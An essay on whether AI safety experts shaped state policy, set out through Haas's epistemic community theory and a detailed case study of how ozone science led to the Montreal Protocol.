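# Did AI Safety Experts Move State Policy? A Test of Epistemic Community Theory

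## What epistemic community theory predicts and how to test it

Epistemic community theory seeks to explain how experts change what governments want and what they agree to with one another. It comes from international relations, where older theories explain a state's conduct by its power, its wealth or the pressure of domestic interests. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave the theory its standard form in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. He argued that when ministers and diplomats face a problem they do not understand, and so cannot tell where their country's interest lies, they turn to specialists. A network of specialists who agree among themselves can then end up defining that interest as well as the policy. Scholars have since applied the theory to whaling, nuclear arms control, acid rain and AIDS. AI safety, the effort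 to keep advanced AI from causing grave harm, is a newer candidate.

It is puzzling that AI safety experts got a hearing but little binding law on catastrophic risk has followed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading figures from China's AI community took part in both, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva to discuss AI, the first forum on the subject to include them all, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yet diplomacy remains slow and fragmented while recognition of catastrophic risk grows, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026). China Focus'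 *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) points out that American and Chinese researchers still work together on AI governance, but their governments do not coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement. Daniel Kalish, in a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, argues that the AI safety community had many of the attributes Haas described but failed to win lasting influence in either country because great-power competition got in the way. Whether he is right depends on what the theory claims, which is more specific than the usual summary that "experts matter".

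### Which experts count

Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over the knowledge that policy in that domain needs. Its members share four things. They share principled beliefs, which are the values that give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change the outcome. They accept the same tests of validity, so they can settle among themselves whether a finding stands. They also pursue a common policy enterprise, a set of measures they apply their professional skill to because they think people will be better off for it.

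Economists and engineers can form an epistemic community, as natural scientists can, provided that society respects their knowledge. A whole profession does not qualify. Economists in general disagree about too much and want too many different things, but Haas thought that the followers of John Maynard Keynes, who shared a theory of slumps and a programme for ending them, could form an epistemic community. The communities that he and his co-authors studied were fairly small.

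Haas sorted the groups involved in a policy debate by which of these things their members share, roughly as follows.

| Group | Values shared? | Causal beliefs shared? | Knowledge base | Policy interests shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Consensual | Yes |
| Interest groups and social movements | Yes | No | Disputed or absent | Yes |
| Disciplines and professions | No | Yes | Consensual | No |
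| Bureaucratic coalitions | No | No | Disputed or absent | Yes |
| Legislators and single agencies | No | No | Disputed or absent | No |

"Consensual" here means that the relevant experts accept the findings. In the negotiations over whaling, the scientists who study whales were the epistemic community, the whaling industry's managers were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Environmentalists and scientists might well back the same measure, but they differ in why they think it would work. Haas sees bureaucracies as different again because they act largely to protect their missions and budgets. An expert who takes a post in a ministry still belongs to the community as long as its shared beliefs guide the expert's advice.

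Haas inferred from these distinctions that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Claire Dunlop's handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities* (2011) reviews two decades of work on the theory. She reads Haas as treating shared causal beliefs and shared tests of validity as non-negotiable, so that a community would hold back its advice if it could not settle a serious challenge by its own tests. Haas did expect members to have ordinary disagreements, sometimes fierce ones, and to refine their consensus through them.

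The withdrawal claim is demanding, and researchers will seldom be able to observe it because few communities ever meet a finding that refutes their shared beliefs. They can more easily test a weaker version, which is whether the experts say what evidence would change their minds and revise their advice when such evidence arrives. Few scholars have tested even that. Dunlop counted some 638 works that cite Haas's article and found that they rarely identify a community by its four shared beliefs. More often, they use "epistemic community" for any experts who give advice. Anyone who applies the label this loosely to AI safety experts assumes that they form an epistemic community, which needs to be shown first.

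The theory is about whether experts influence policy, not whether they are right. Haas accepted that a community supplies knowledge its members agree on, and that this knowledge can be wrong. Proof that AI experts did or did not move a government would therefore not settle whether AI threatens human survival.

### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's causal chain runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutionalisation. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (Machoň 2023) tests the theory on the problem of debris in orbit. Dead satellites and discarded rocket parts circle the Earth, in low orbits at up to eight kilometres a second, and a collision at that speed can destroy a working spacecraft. Uncertainty arises because each state that launches satellites is affected by what the others leave behind, and its diplomats cannot judge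 the danger unaided. In the interpretation stage, specialists from international associations for astronautics, space research and space law explained the problem and got it onto the agenda of the United Nations committee that deals with outer space. In the institutionalisation stage, experts working through a standing body of national space agencies influenced the committee to adopt guidelines against creating more debris, which gave their advice an official status.

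Haas argued that decision makers turn to experts under a specific kind of uncertainty, which arises when states depend heavily on one another's choices or when an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Governments then lack knowledge of how some physical or social process works and what would probably happen if they intervened. Haas excluded guesses about other states' intentions and about the probability of single events. His definition therefore excludes a bare estimate that AI has, say, a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, since that is a guess about a single event. The theory does cover explanations of how a system could come to evade its developers' control and which safeguards would prevent it. If a government holds back because it doubts a rival's word, scientists' explanations of machine learning will not resolve that doubt.

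Decision makers do not always notice how little they understand, and routine keeps them following the same policies. Haas thought it often takes a shock to change this, such as a crisis, an accident, or a policy that visibly fails. After a shock, leaders may no longer know who their allies are or which policy will keep them in office, and standard procedures may stop working. Experts can also cause the shock themselves when a striking finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and politicians.

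Experts exert their influence by interpreting the problem for governments. They may tell a government directly what its interest is, or they may point out which features of the problem matter and let officials work out the interest themselves. Either way, they shape the options. By explaining why a measure would fail, they can remove it from consideration before anyone votes, which gives them some control over a choice that formally remains with the politicians.

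This influence lasts through institutionalisation, as members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their views shape decisions even when nobody consults them personally. Officials they persuade in one country then persuade officials in others, and the experts spread their ideas abroad through conferences, journals and joint research. In the special issue's concluding article, *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, Emanuel Adler and Haas (1992) argued that influence persists mainly through the institutions that experts help to create. If they are right, cooperation can continue after the balance of power under which it began has changed.

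### What Haas conceded

Leaders consult experts for many reasons, some of them political. A minister may want a report that justifies a policy already chosen, an adviser to blame if the policy goes wrong, or figures that support waiting. Haas never claimed that experts rule, but he did say that experts consulted for such reasons sometimes push policy towards ends the politicians never intended. Dunlop's review found communities that governments had assembled for a purpose. The committee that prepared Europe's monetary union, for example, worked out how to reach a goal its sponsors had already set. An invitation to advise is therefore poor evidence of influence, and a test must establish whether the decision maker wanted something different afterwards.

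Power also limits experts' influence. Haas wrote that international and national structures shape and constrain what experts can achieve. He treated John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, published in the same special issue, as a limiting case, a sign that experts may be able to agree only at some distance from politics. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived, and that politics tended to determine the outcome where the evidence was ambiguous and experts had split into factions.

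Agreement among experts may also count against a treaty. In Haas's example of commodity trade, specialists came to agree, as knowledge of the markets improved, that cooperation would bring no joint gain, and attempts at coordination collapsed. The theory thus predicts cooperation only where experts' causal beliefs show a need for it. For AI, experts would have to show each major state that it does better under joint restraint than in a race, which takes much more than showing that AI is dangerous.

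Even a sound consensus can lead to different policies in different places. Dunlop's studies of growth hormones in farming found that expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and that each government used its experts to justify its own policy.

These concessions make the theory more believable but harder to test. A supporter can credit every treaty to the experts and blame every missing treaty on power. The only protection is to decide beforehand under what conditions experts should succeed, then check whether those conditions held.

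### When experts should succeed

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Mai'a K. Davis Cross, 2013) lists conditions that make experts more persuasive, condensed from Anthony Zito's summary of findings by about a dozen scholars. Experts persuade more easily when the issue is complex or new and also politically salient, and when decision makers are unhappy with existing policy. They need access to all the top decision makers who matter. They do better when they shape the terms of the initial debate than when they try to sway the final decision, and better in the technocratic stages of policy than in contests over broad political beliefs. Their chances also improve when competing networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims.

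The remaining conditions concern what Cross calls policy field coherence. Experts are more likely to influence policy when they have respected quantitative data rather than subjective evidence, when they study nature (the atmosphere, for example) rather than society, and when their aims fit the norms of the institutions they address.

Some of the conditions on this list conflict. A salient issue gets ministers' attention, but it also attracts rivals and moves the issue out of the quiet technical committees where experts do best. Similarly, good data are likely to be scarce on a new and uncertain problem. AI meets some of the conditions awkwardly. It is new, complex and very salient, but it is also a product that companies build, sell and keep changing, which makes it a less promising subject than the ozone layer, whose chemistry is stable. The theory therefore roughly predicts a weaker record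 for AI experts than for atmospheric chemists, and finding one would not by itself refute the theory.

Cross's own hypothesis is that communities with more internal cohesion have more influence. The four signs of cohesion are competitive selection and common training; frequent, good-quality meetings, especially informal ones in small groups; shared professional norms; and a common culture, by which Cross means a sense of purpose and identity. None of these is strictly necessary, and their combined strength is what matters. A cohesive group can survive disagreements on substance because its members trust the way they settle them.

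Cross disagrees with Haas about uncertainty, which Cross sees as the normal condition of world politics. In Cross's view, more uncertainty does not reliably give experts more influence. Governments may well consult experts after a crisis without following their advice, and the experts they listen to may be those who were already established. If Haas is right, advice that officials used to ignore should start to change policy after a shock, whereas Cross's view implies that gains in influence should go to a group that already had standing and cohesion, perhaps gradually and in years without a shock.

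### How to trace influence

Haas called his research techniques "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the community's members, who often appear on the delegation lists of successive intergovernmental meetings or among the people who draft background papers and brief diplomats. The researcher then establishes the members' principled and causal beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, memoirs and interviews, and traces what they did and whom they reached at several points in time. Finally, the researcher asks which credible alternatives the experts' intervention ruled out, and whether something else explains the decision equally well.

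Political scientists call this step-by-step reconstruction of a decision "process tracing". Dunlop still considers it the best method for testing the theory, and sees value in the underused method of counterfactual analysis, which means working out what would have happened without the experts. The simplest check is the order of events. If a proposal appears in the experts' papers, then in the briefing notes, then in the law, the experts may have influenced the law; if ministers had announced it before they met the experts, the claim of influence fails. Details are better evidence than general aims. Many people might press for "safe AI", but an unusual threshold or testing duty that one group had proposed and no one else wanted can be traced to that group.

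Machoň's study of space debris usefully stated four conditions in advance. The actors had to be genuine epistemic communities, debris had to create uncertainty and therefore demand for their help, they had to put debris on the agenda, and the eventual decision had to match their interest. The last condition is too weak to support a causal claim. A decision can match the experts' wishes simply because powerful states wanted the same thing. Haas's search for foreclosed alternatives and rival explanations is meant to detect such cases.

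He also asked for comparisons between countries or organisations where a community was active and those where it was not, and between the years before, during and after its activity. The comparison across countries is difficult for AI safety because the United States and China, the obvious pair, both had concerned scientists at work. The Carnegie Endowment traces the Chinese concern to a small group in the late 2010s. Comparing the two countries can suggest which conditions helped or hurt the experts, but it cannot show what a government does without them. It is more useful for that purpose to compare one country over time, or to include states whose leaders had no such advisers.

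### A scale of outcomes

"Influence" can mean anything from a handshake at a summit to a treaty. Haas's best-known case, the international agreement to protect the ozone layer, has encouraged readers to judge other experts against the top of that range. Dunlop objects that international coordination is the most experts can achieve, so it is a bad standard for judging them. A sensible test would rank the possible outcomes and ask whether the experts caused each one.

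| Outcome | What counts as reaching it | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Decision makers meet the experts, invite them to summits or appoint them as advisers | Officials on uncertain ground do not seek them out, or do so only after fixing the policy |
| Agenda | Governments take up catastrophic AI risk as a matter for discussion or decision | Companies, campaigners or the press put it there without the experts' help |
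| Official wording | A declaration or strategy adopts the experts' account of the danger | Governments borrow the vocabulary and leave out the causal claim |
| Institution | Governments create a lasting body, post or procedure to study or manage the risk | The body changes no decision, or mainly serves an aim its founders already had |
| Domestic binding rule | A law or order places legal duties on those who develop or deploy AI | Lawmakers would have adopted the same duties without the experts |
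| Binding international agreement | States accept legal duties towards one another | The treaty follows from power or trade alone, or states refuse one although the conditions for expert influence hold |

The important distinction is between institutions and binding domestic rules. Binding action creates a legal duty through a statute, an order or a treaty, unlike a declaration, a guideline or a company's voluntary pledge. Non-binding measures can still be effective. Engineers learn from the debris guidelines what their peers consider decent conduct, and a pledge that everybody keeps may achieve more than a statute that nobody enforces. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and can do so to please the experts or to put off a harder choice. A duty that costs its own companies money, or limits what it can do against a rival, is better evidence that the government has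 changed its view of its interests.

A binding law can still be lenient, though, or irrelevant to catastrophic risk. For example, a law that requires developers to publish a document is binding even if it does nothing to reduce that risk. An outcome counts in the experts' favour only if its content comes from their policy enterprise, so a severe order that restricts AI for trade or military advantage may not count.

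Governments also don't move up the scale in order. A legislature can pass a law in a country that never set up an AI institute, and governments can reverse earlier changes, most easily changes in wording. Jakub Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in the statement on AI that the Group of Seven large industrial democracies issued at its 2025 summit in Canada. Haas and Adler expected experts' influence to persist through institutions, so an outcome that disappears with a change of government or political mood is weak support for their theory.

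Under this scheme, the absence of a treaty counts against the theory only in some cases. If AI experts turn out to disagree about what causes the danger or what would reduce it, they were never an epistemic community in Haas's sense, and the theory made no prediction about them. If they agreed but could not reach the people who decide, the theory survives, but the assumption that experts get access was wrong. The theory would be damaged if the experts agreed, reached top decision-makers and showed governments a joint gain that those governments could recognise, yet the governments did not change course. It would be equally damaged if politicians wrote a series of binding rules for their own reasons, with no part played by the experts.

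## How ozone science led to a binding treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers first used in refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous. They later used CFCs in air conditioners, foams and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs would destroy ozone, and by 1990 governments had agreed to end CFC production. Supporters of epistemic community theory regard this agreement as the theory's clearest success, but American law, corporate strategy and a bargain that was unusually good for the United States also helped bring it about.

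### From hypothesis to phase-out

The two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, started from the fact that CFCs barely react with anything. This makes them safe in a kitchen, but it also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a catalytic chain, coming out of each round of reactions unchanged and able to start another. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but the idea was alarming because researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* one estimate that a 1% loss would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

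The United States, which accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, reacted quickly. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", but American consumers cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. This wording allowed the agency to act on a prediction. In 1978 it banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential sprays, and production of such aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

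Most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another big producer. As American emissions fell, Europe became the largest source.

The American effort also stalled after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, as his administration lost interest in new controls. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols had they known in 1977 what they knew by then. A year later the United States reversed itself and asked other countries to copy its ban, but the Europeans refused. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for joint research and information exchange but set no limits on CFCs. The countries that wanted limits, among them the United States, Canada and the Nordic states, did secure an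 agreement to reopen talks on a protocol and try to finish within two years, according to *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023).

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply each southern spring. By one reading of the data, total ozone there had dropped by 40% between 1957 and 1984. NASA's satellite measurements soon showed that the thinning covered the entire continent. These findings were the first measured evidence that the ozone layer was being destroyed, and nobody could yet explain the loss.

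The following year, scientists sponsored by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and others published a three-volume assessment of the whole field. They concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. DuPont changed its position the same year and backed an international freeze on emissions, although it still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent hazard.

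Formal negotiations began in December 1986. The United States proposed an eventual cut of 95%, and the European Community proposed a freeze. On 16 September 1987 delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol. Its parties had to halve their CFCs by 1998 and freeze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before cutting it, and the parties would restrict trade with countries that did not join.

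The best evidence came after the signing. On 30 September 1987 scientists presented results from that year's Antarctic expedition at a press conference in Washington. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a review group set up by NASA, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was declining worldwide. Within weeks DuPont pledged to phase out its CFC production. The head of the EPA called for a total ban that September, and the twelve members of the European Community agreed on one in March 1989. In London in June 1990 the parties to the protocol agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000 and to phase out halons and carbon tetrachloride, a solvent.

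### Who the experts were and where they sat

Haas explained the treaty in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), for which he conducted more than thirty-five interviews and read files from UNEP and the US State Department. He credited a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers, which gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its members worked by persuading individuals and by what Haas called "the capture of various decision-making channels". He thought their most important effect was indirect, because influencing the United States and DuPont changed the conditions under which every other government and firm had to decide.

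UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching chart of the members Haas identified, lists fourteen people. Two worked for UNEP, including its executive director, Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist. Ten worked in the United States, including Molina, Rowland and other university and NASA scientists. Three of the ten were senior officials: Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, and John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department's bureau for oceans, environment and science. Benedick was also the chief American negotiator. Germany and Britain each have one member, a scientist at a research institute, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union have none.

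National positions followed roughly the same pattern. The United States, where members held high office, pressed for the deepest cuts, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government was among the most stubborn opponents of controls. Farman worked for a polar research institute rather than a ministry, and the other two Britons on the chart, Robert Watson and Peter Usher, had gone to NASA and UNEP. On Haas's account, British research had little effect on British policy until the scientists behind it had a way into government.

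But the same countries also differed in other ways. American firms had already lost most of their aerosol market, and British policy was tied to ICI's exports. Comparing one country over time doesn't settle the matter either. Britain changed its position between 1988 and 1990, after an official review group had published two reports on stratospheric ozone, but by then ICI had also seen that it could make money from substitutes, as Sunstein notes. The American reversal of 1983 fits Haas's argument even less well. The atmospheric scientists were the same, but William Ruckelshaus had replaced Anne Gorsuch as head of the EPA. Experts may need sympathetic officials, and presidents appoint those officials.

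If Thomas and Benedick count as members of the community because they shared its beliefs and fought for its programme, then the claim that the community moved the EPA and the State Department is also partly true by definition. The theory does expect experts to work through officials, but the claim requires evidence that these officials won an argument they would otherwise have lost. The declassified record of 1987 provides unusually good evidence on this question.

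### The argument in Reagan's cabinet

In early 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House science office, among others, tried to soften the American negotiating position, according to *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the National Security Archive's annotated collection of the documents. They reopened debate over the science as well as the economics. Paul Gigot, a White House aide, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down.

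The president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had itself been doubtful about regulation, gave the sceptics their first serious setback. On 15 May, in a one-page memo titled *Ozone Background Paper*, Thomas Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born before 2076. Using the standard value for a statistical life and discounting future deaths, Moore valued that benefit at $1,328 billion, about a hundred times the cost of at most $13 billion. The benefit figure left out avoided cataracts, non-fatal cancers and crop damage. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, and Moore thought it was also justified, though its ratio of benefits to costs was much lower.

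Cabinet members still disagreed a month later. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the memo that went to Reagan on 18 June, set out ten issues and recorded which agencies backed each option. The second-stage cut of 30% was the most contentious issue.

| Option for the further 30% cut | Agencies in favour |
|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two thirds of the parties vote to stop it | EPA, State |
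| Only if a majority of the parties vote for it after a scientific review | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, the trade representative, the Council on Environmental Quality |
| Do not schedule it now | Commerce, Interior, the White House science office |

Reagan chose the automatic cut. The only two agencies that had asked for it were the two in which Haas's community held senior posts, and documents link the decision to the community's members. On 9 June, in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987) advised the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, to hold out for a strong accord. Whitehead and Thomas made that case to the president on 18 June, and Whitehead followed up with a letter to the White House chief of staff. On 24 June, Reagan approved every position the State Department wanted. The treaty that delegates adopted in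 September contained the combined 50% cut, the kind of traceable detail that a claim of influence needs.

Why Reagan agreed is less clear. He wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't have the answers, and no document explains what happened over the next six days. Benedick credited the secretary of state, George Shultz. The National Security Archive also cites the economists' analysis and the political weakness of the administration's conservatives during the Iran-Contra hearings. Doctors also removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987. Thomas told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that business was on board and that there was a market for alternatives.

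Reagan's advisers were worried about Congress as well. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least half, and under the 1977 law a court could force the EPA to act even if the talks failed. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its talking points for the 18 June meeting, the Council of Economic Advisers warned that controls on American firms alone would give foreign producers "a free ride". Without a treaty, then, the administration probably faced regulation at home anyway. Scientists contributed to this pressure, since the 1977 law followed from the alarm that Molina and Rowland raised, but so did consumers and senators.

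### The cost-benefit case

Sunstein thinks the costs and benefits to the United States explain most of why the treaty came about. In his view, the United States pushed for it because it stood to gain far more than it would lose, and its decision largely determined the outcome. He relies on EPA estimates, which also cover a scenario in which the United States acted alone.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
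|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The middle column, which shows the United States acting alone, matters most to his argument. Acting alone would only have delayed the loss of ozone, since other countries' emissions would have destroyed nearly as much by 2100, but the delay was still worth about 65 times its cost. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by polluting whatever the others do and only an enforceable agreement can protect them all. It wanted others to join because the treaty would more than double its benefits.

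These numbers probably didn't persuade anyone in Reagan's cabinet. They describe the finished treaty, and the EPA's full study of the American rules, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), is dated eleven months after Montreal. The cabinet had Moore's memo, which supported the same conclusion. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann goes further and denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive. He argues that a coalition of scientists and officials won despite long resistance from the White House, helped by accidents such as the Greens entering the German parliament, and by American manufacturers wanting their European competitors regulated too.

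The documents partly support both accounts. Grundmann understates the role of the economists, who changed sides and gave wavering officials a reason to follow. But Sunstein's account does not explain the automatic 30% cut. Every agency had access to a favourable analysis, yet nine of the eleven still preferred to wait for a review or a vote. Moore himself had expected a further review before the cut. The analysis made it easy to choose some kind of treaty, but officials at State and the EPA secured a stronger one than the analysis required.

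The cost-benefit case depends on the scientists' work rather than competing with it. Moore took the estimated deaths from the EPA's risk assessment, which relied on atmospheric scientists' models of ozone loss. The economists add that success also depended on the cost of controls. That cost would have had to be about a hundred times higher to cancel the gain from the freeze and first cut, and the same scientific findings might well then have led to a weak treaty or none.

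### Agreed facts and useful pictures

The benefits looked so large partly because the EPA projected them so far into the future. It estimated that more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, against about 200,000 if CFC emissions were halved. The sceptics objected that nobody could foresee medicine or behaviour that far ahead. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, made a broader complaint in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, which attacks the agency's later ozone rules and argues that the EPA grossly overstated the risks. With the same chemistry, a shorter horizon or a higher discount rate would have made controls look less urgent.

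Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) examines choices like this. She agrees with Haas that a small group of experts with few conventional resources had a great effect, but disagrees that they did so by giving governments an agreed body of facts. She focuses on "knowledge brokers", who move between science and policy and select, translate and frame scientists' findings. The same findings can support a freeze or a phase-out depending on who presents them and how. She therefore treats knowledge and power as shaping each other, whereas Haas treats consensus as something experts bring to politics from outside.

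Her best evidence is the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments signed the treaty without a scientific consensus on what caused the hole, although many people assume that scientists had already shown it was CFCs. Negotiators had deliberately kept the hole out of the talks. The Americans insisted on this because the measurements were inconsistent and an unexpected finding from Antarctica could have wrecked the negotiations. Delegates were supposed to rely on models of average global ozone loss. Even the 1986 assessment mentioned an "ozone hole" only in connection with a volcanic eruption and unusual air circulation.

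Evidence of the ozone hole still reached the negotiators. Watson, who chaired the assessment and worked for NASA, had early access to the agency's satellite maps, and Grevsmühl and Briday found that he showed them to British scientists, other researchers and delegates at Montreal. NASA's staff had turned 140,000 daily measurements into a few bands of vivid colour, which made a gradual thinning look like a hole with an edge. One delegate compared the effect to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it.

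This is good evidence that the pictures reached the negotiators, but weaker evidence that they changed the treaty, because it comes largely from participants' memories in later interviews. Grevsmühl and Briday also concede that the press covered ozone less than Chernobyl or the *Challenger* disaster and printed only a handful of the pictures. No one has identified a government that changed its vote because of the pictures.

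Litfin's challenge narrows what "consensus" can mean here. Scientists' shared knowledge mostly settled what to regulate. They agreed on which chemicals mattered most, and the State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* cited that agreement as the basis for the list of gases to regulate. Most also believed, as the Domestic Policy Council told Reagan, that significant ozone loss was likely by 2040 without global action. But they had not agreed on how deep the cuts should be, which bargaining and framing settled instead. Halving CFCs was a compromise between a 95% cut and a freeze, though some modelling suggested that it would keep further ozone losses low.

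### Firms, trade and the design of the treaty

Haas counts DuPont among the actors whose positions the experts changed, but this is a poor description of the company's first shift, in 1986. Chemists were making progress on substitutes at the time, and CFCs were not especially profitable. DuPont could also expect to do better than its foreign rivals in a market for substitutes, provided that the rivals had to give up CFCs too. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that scholars have focused too much on states that force technology on companies and have missed the power of companies that control the technology.

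DuPont's 1988 pledge is better evidence that the scientists had influence. The treaty allowed DuPont to go on producing half its CFCs, but the company decided to give up the rest soon after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. DuPont still had commercial motives, but it had had them the year before as well, whereas the panel's finding was new.

The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's design. Without a penalty for staying out, a country could have attracted the factories leaving the signatories and sold CFCs to the world. The protocol prevented this by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-parties. Once most countries with large markets had joined, a country outside had few customers, so joining became the better choice even for a government that cared little about ozone. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has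 to enforce participation as well as compliance, though he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy when applied to climate change.

Barrett and Sunstein differ on how much of this was necessary. Sunstein points out that many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required, which they would hardly have done if they were tempted to cheat, though he admits they may have done so only because the treaty was coming. The need is clearer for developing countries, which saw little to gain for themselves and needed a grace period and money. Atmospheric science had no bearing on any of these provisions. The cabinet paper of June 1987 justified the trade article as a way to stop outsiders from profiting and to protect American industry.

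The scientists had more to do with the assessment process that kept the treaty developing. Until the late 1970s each country had organised its own ozone assessments, usually through a single institution, and opponents could dismiss the results as the work of an interested party. The 1986 assessment was international, and its sponsors had no say in its conclusions. The Montreal Protocol then required the parties to review their controls in light of reports by expert panels, starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The OECD counts this formal link between science, economics, technology and regulation among the treaty's main innovations, along with its procedure for tightening the limits step by step.

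Edward Parson, whose history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* appeared in 2003, thinks that the panels on technology were at least as important as those on the atmosphere. Their members included engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who knew whether circuit boards could be cleaned or foam blown without them. Once these engineers reported that substitutes worked, manufacturers could no longer tell governments that deeper cuts were impossible. The engineers also took what they had learned back to their firms. On this view, the early treaty depended on a group of determined American officials who held to an extreme position for months, and its later success depended on regular assessments in which experts kept finding that further cuts would be cheap. This account of the later success fits Haas's theory quite well. The assessments outlived the politics of 1987, and in 2022 the panels found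 the ozone layer on course to recover within decades. However, many of the experts who mattered most in this phase were not atmospheric scientists, and some worked for the firms under regulation.

### How much the scientists explain

The scientists had the most influence on outcomes near the bottom of the scale set out earlier. No voter or minister could have noticed CFCs thinning the ozone layer. Without Molina and Rowland, the subject would have reached the agenda years later, if at all, and there would have been no Clean Air Act amendment in 1977 or aerosol ban in 1978. The scientists also determined which gases the treaty covers and produced the assessments.

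The scientists had less influence on the treaty's binding terms. The 50% cut owes a good deal to officials who shared their beliefs, but conditions also favored those officials. The president faced an impatient Congress, the largest CFC producer no longer objected, and the benefits were estimated to exceed the costs a hundredfold. Negotiators and lawyers came up with the trade restrictions and the payments to poorer countries. A fair summary is that expert knowledge was necessary for the treaty but far from sufficient. Nobody can say how strong a treaty the same scientists would have won if CFCs had been expensive to replace.

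Anyone who uses ozone as a model for AI therefore has to check whether the conditions that favoured the ozone treaty also hold for AI. Five of these conditions stand out.

| Condition | Ozone | What to establish for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable damage | Farman's team measured losses over Antarctica from the ground, and NASA confirmed them from space | Whether anyone has measured the harm that the experts warn of, or can estimate it by methods they all accept |
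| One traceable cause | Scientists could name the gases responsible and describe the reactions | Whether the danger comes from a definable set of systems or practices |
| Few producers | DuPont, ICI and a small number of other firms made most CFCs | How many developers matter, and how easily others could take their place |
| Substitutes | Other propellants replaced CFCs in sprays quickly, and industry developed the rest within years | Whether a safer product can do the same job at a tolerable price |
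| Favourable national costs | The United States stood to gain even if it acted alone | Whether a leading state would gain from restraint if its rivals refused to join |

Climate change has been harder to address partly because some of these conditions are missing. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stressed that it has a much broader set of causes than ozone depletion and requires a much larger range of measures. But the conditions can develop over time, partly through regulation. Damage to the ozone layer was not measured until 1985, eleven years after the hypothesis, and American firms looked for substitutes partly because the 1978 ban had given them a reason to. If AI lacks one of the five conditions today, a treaty is less likely for now, but early regulation might help supply what is missing.

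## How far AI safety experts agree with one another

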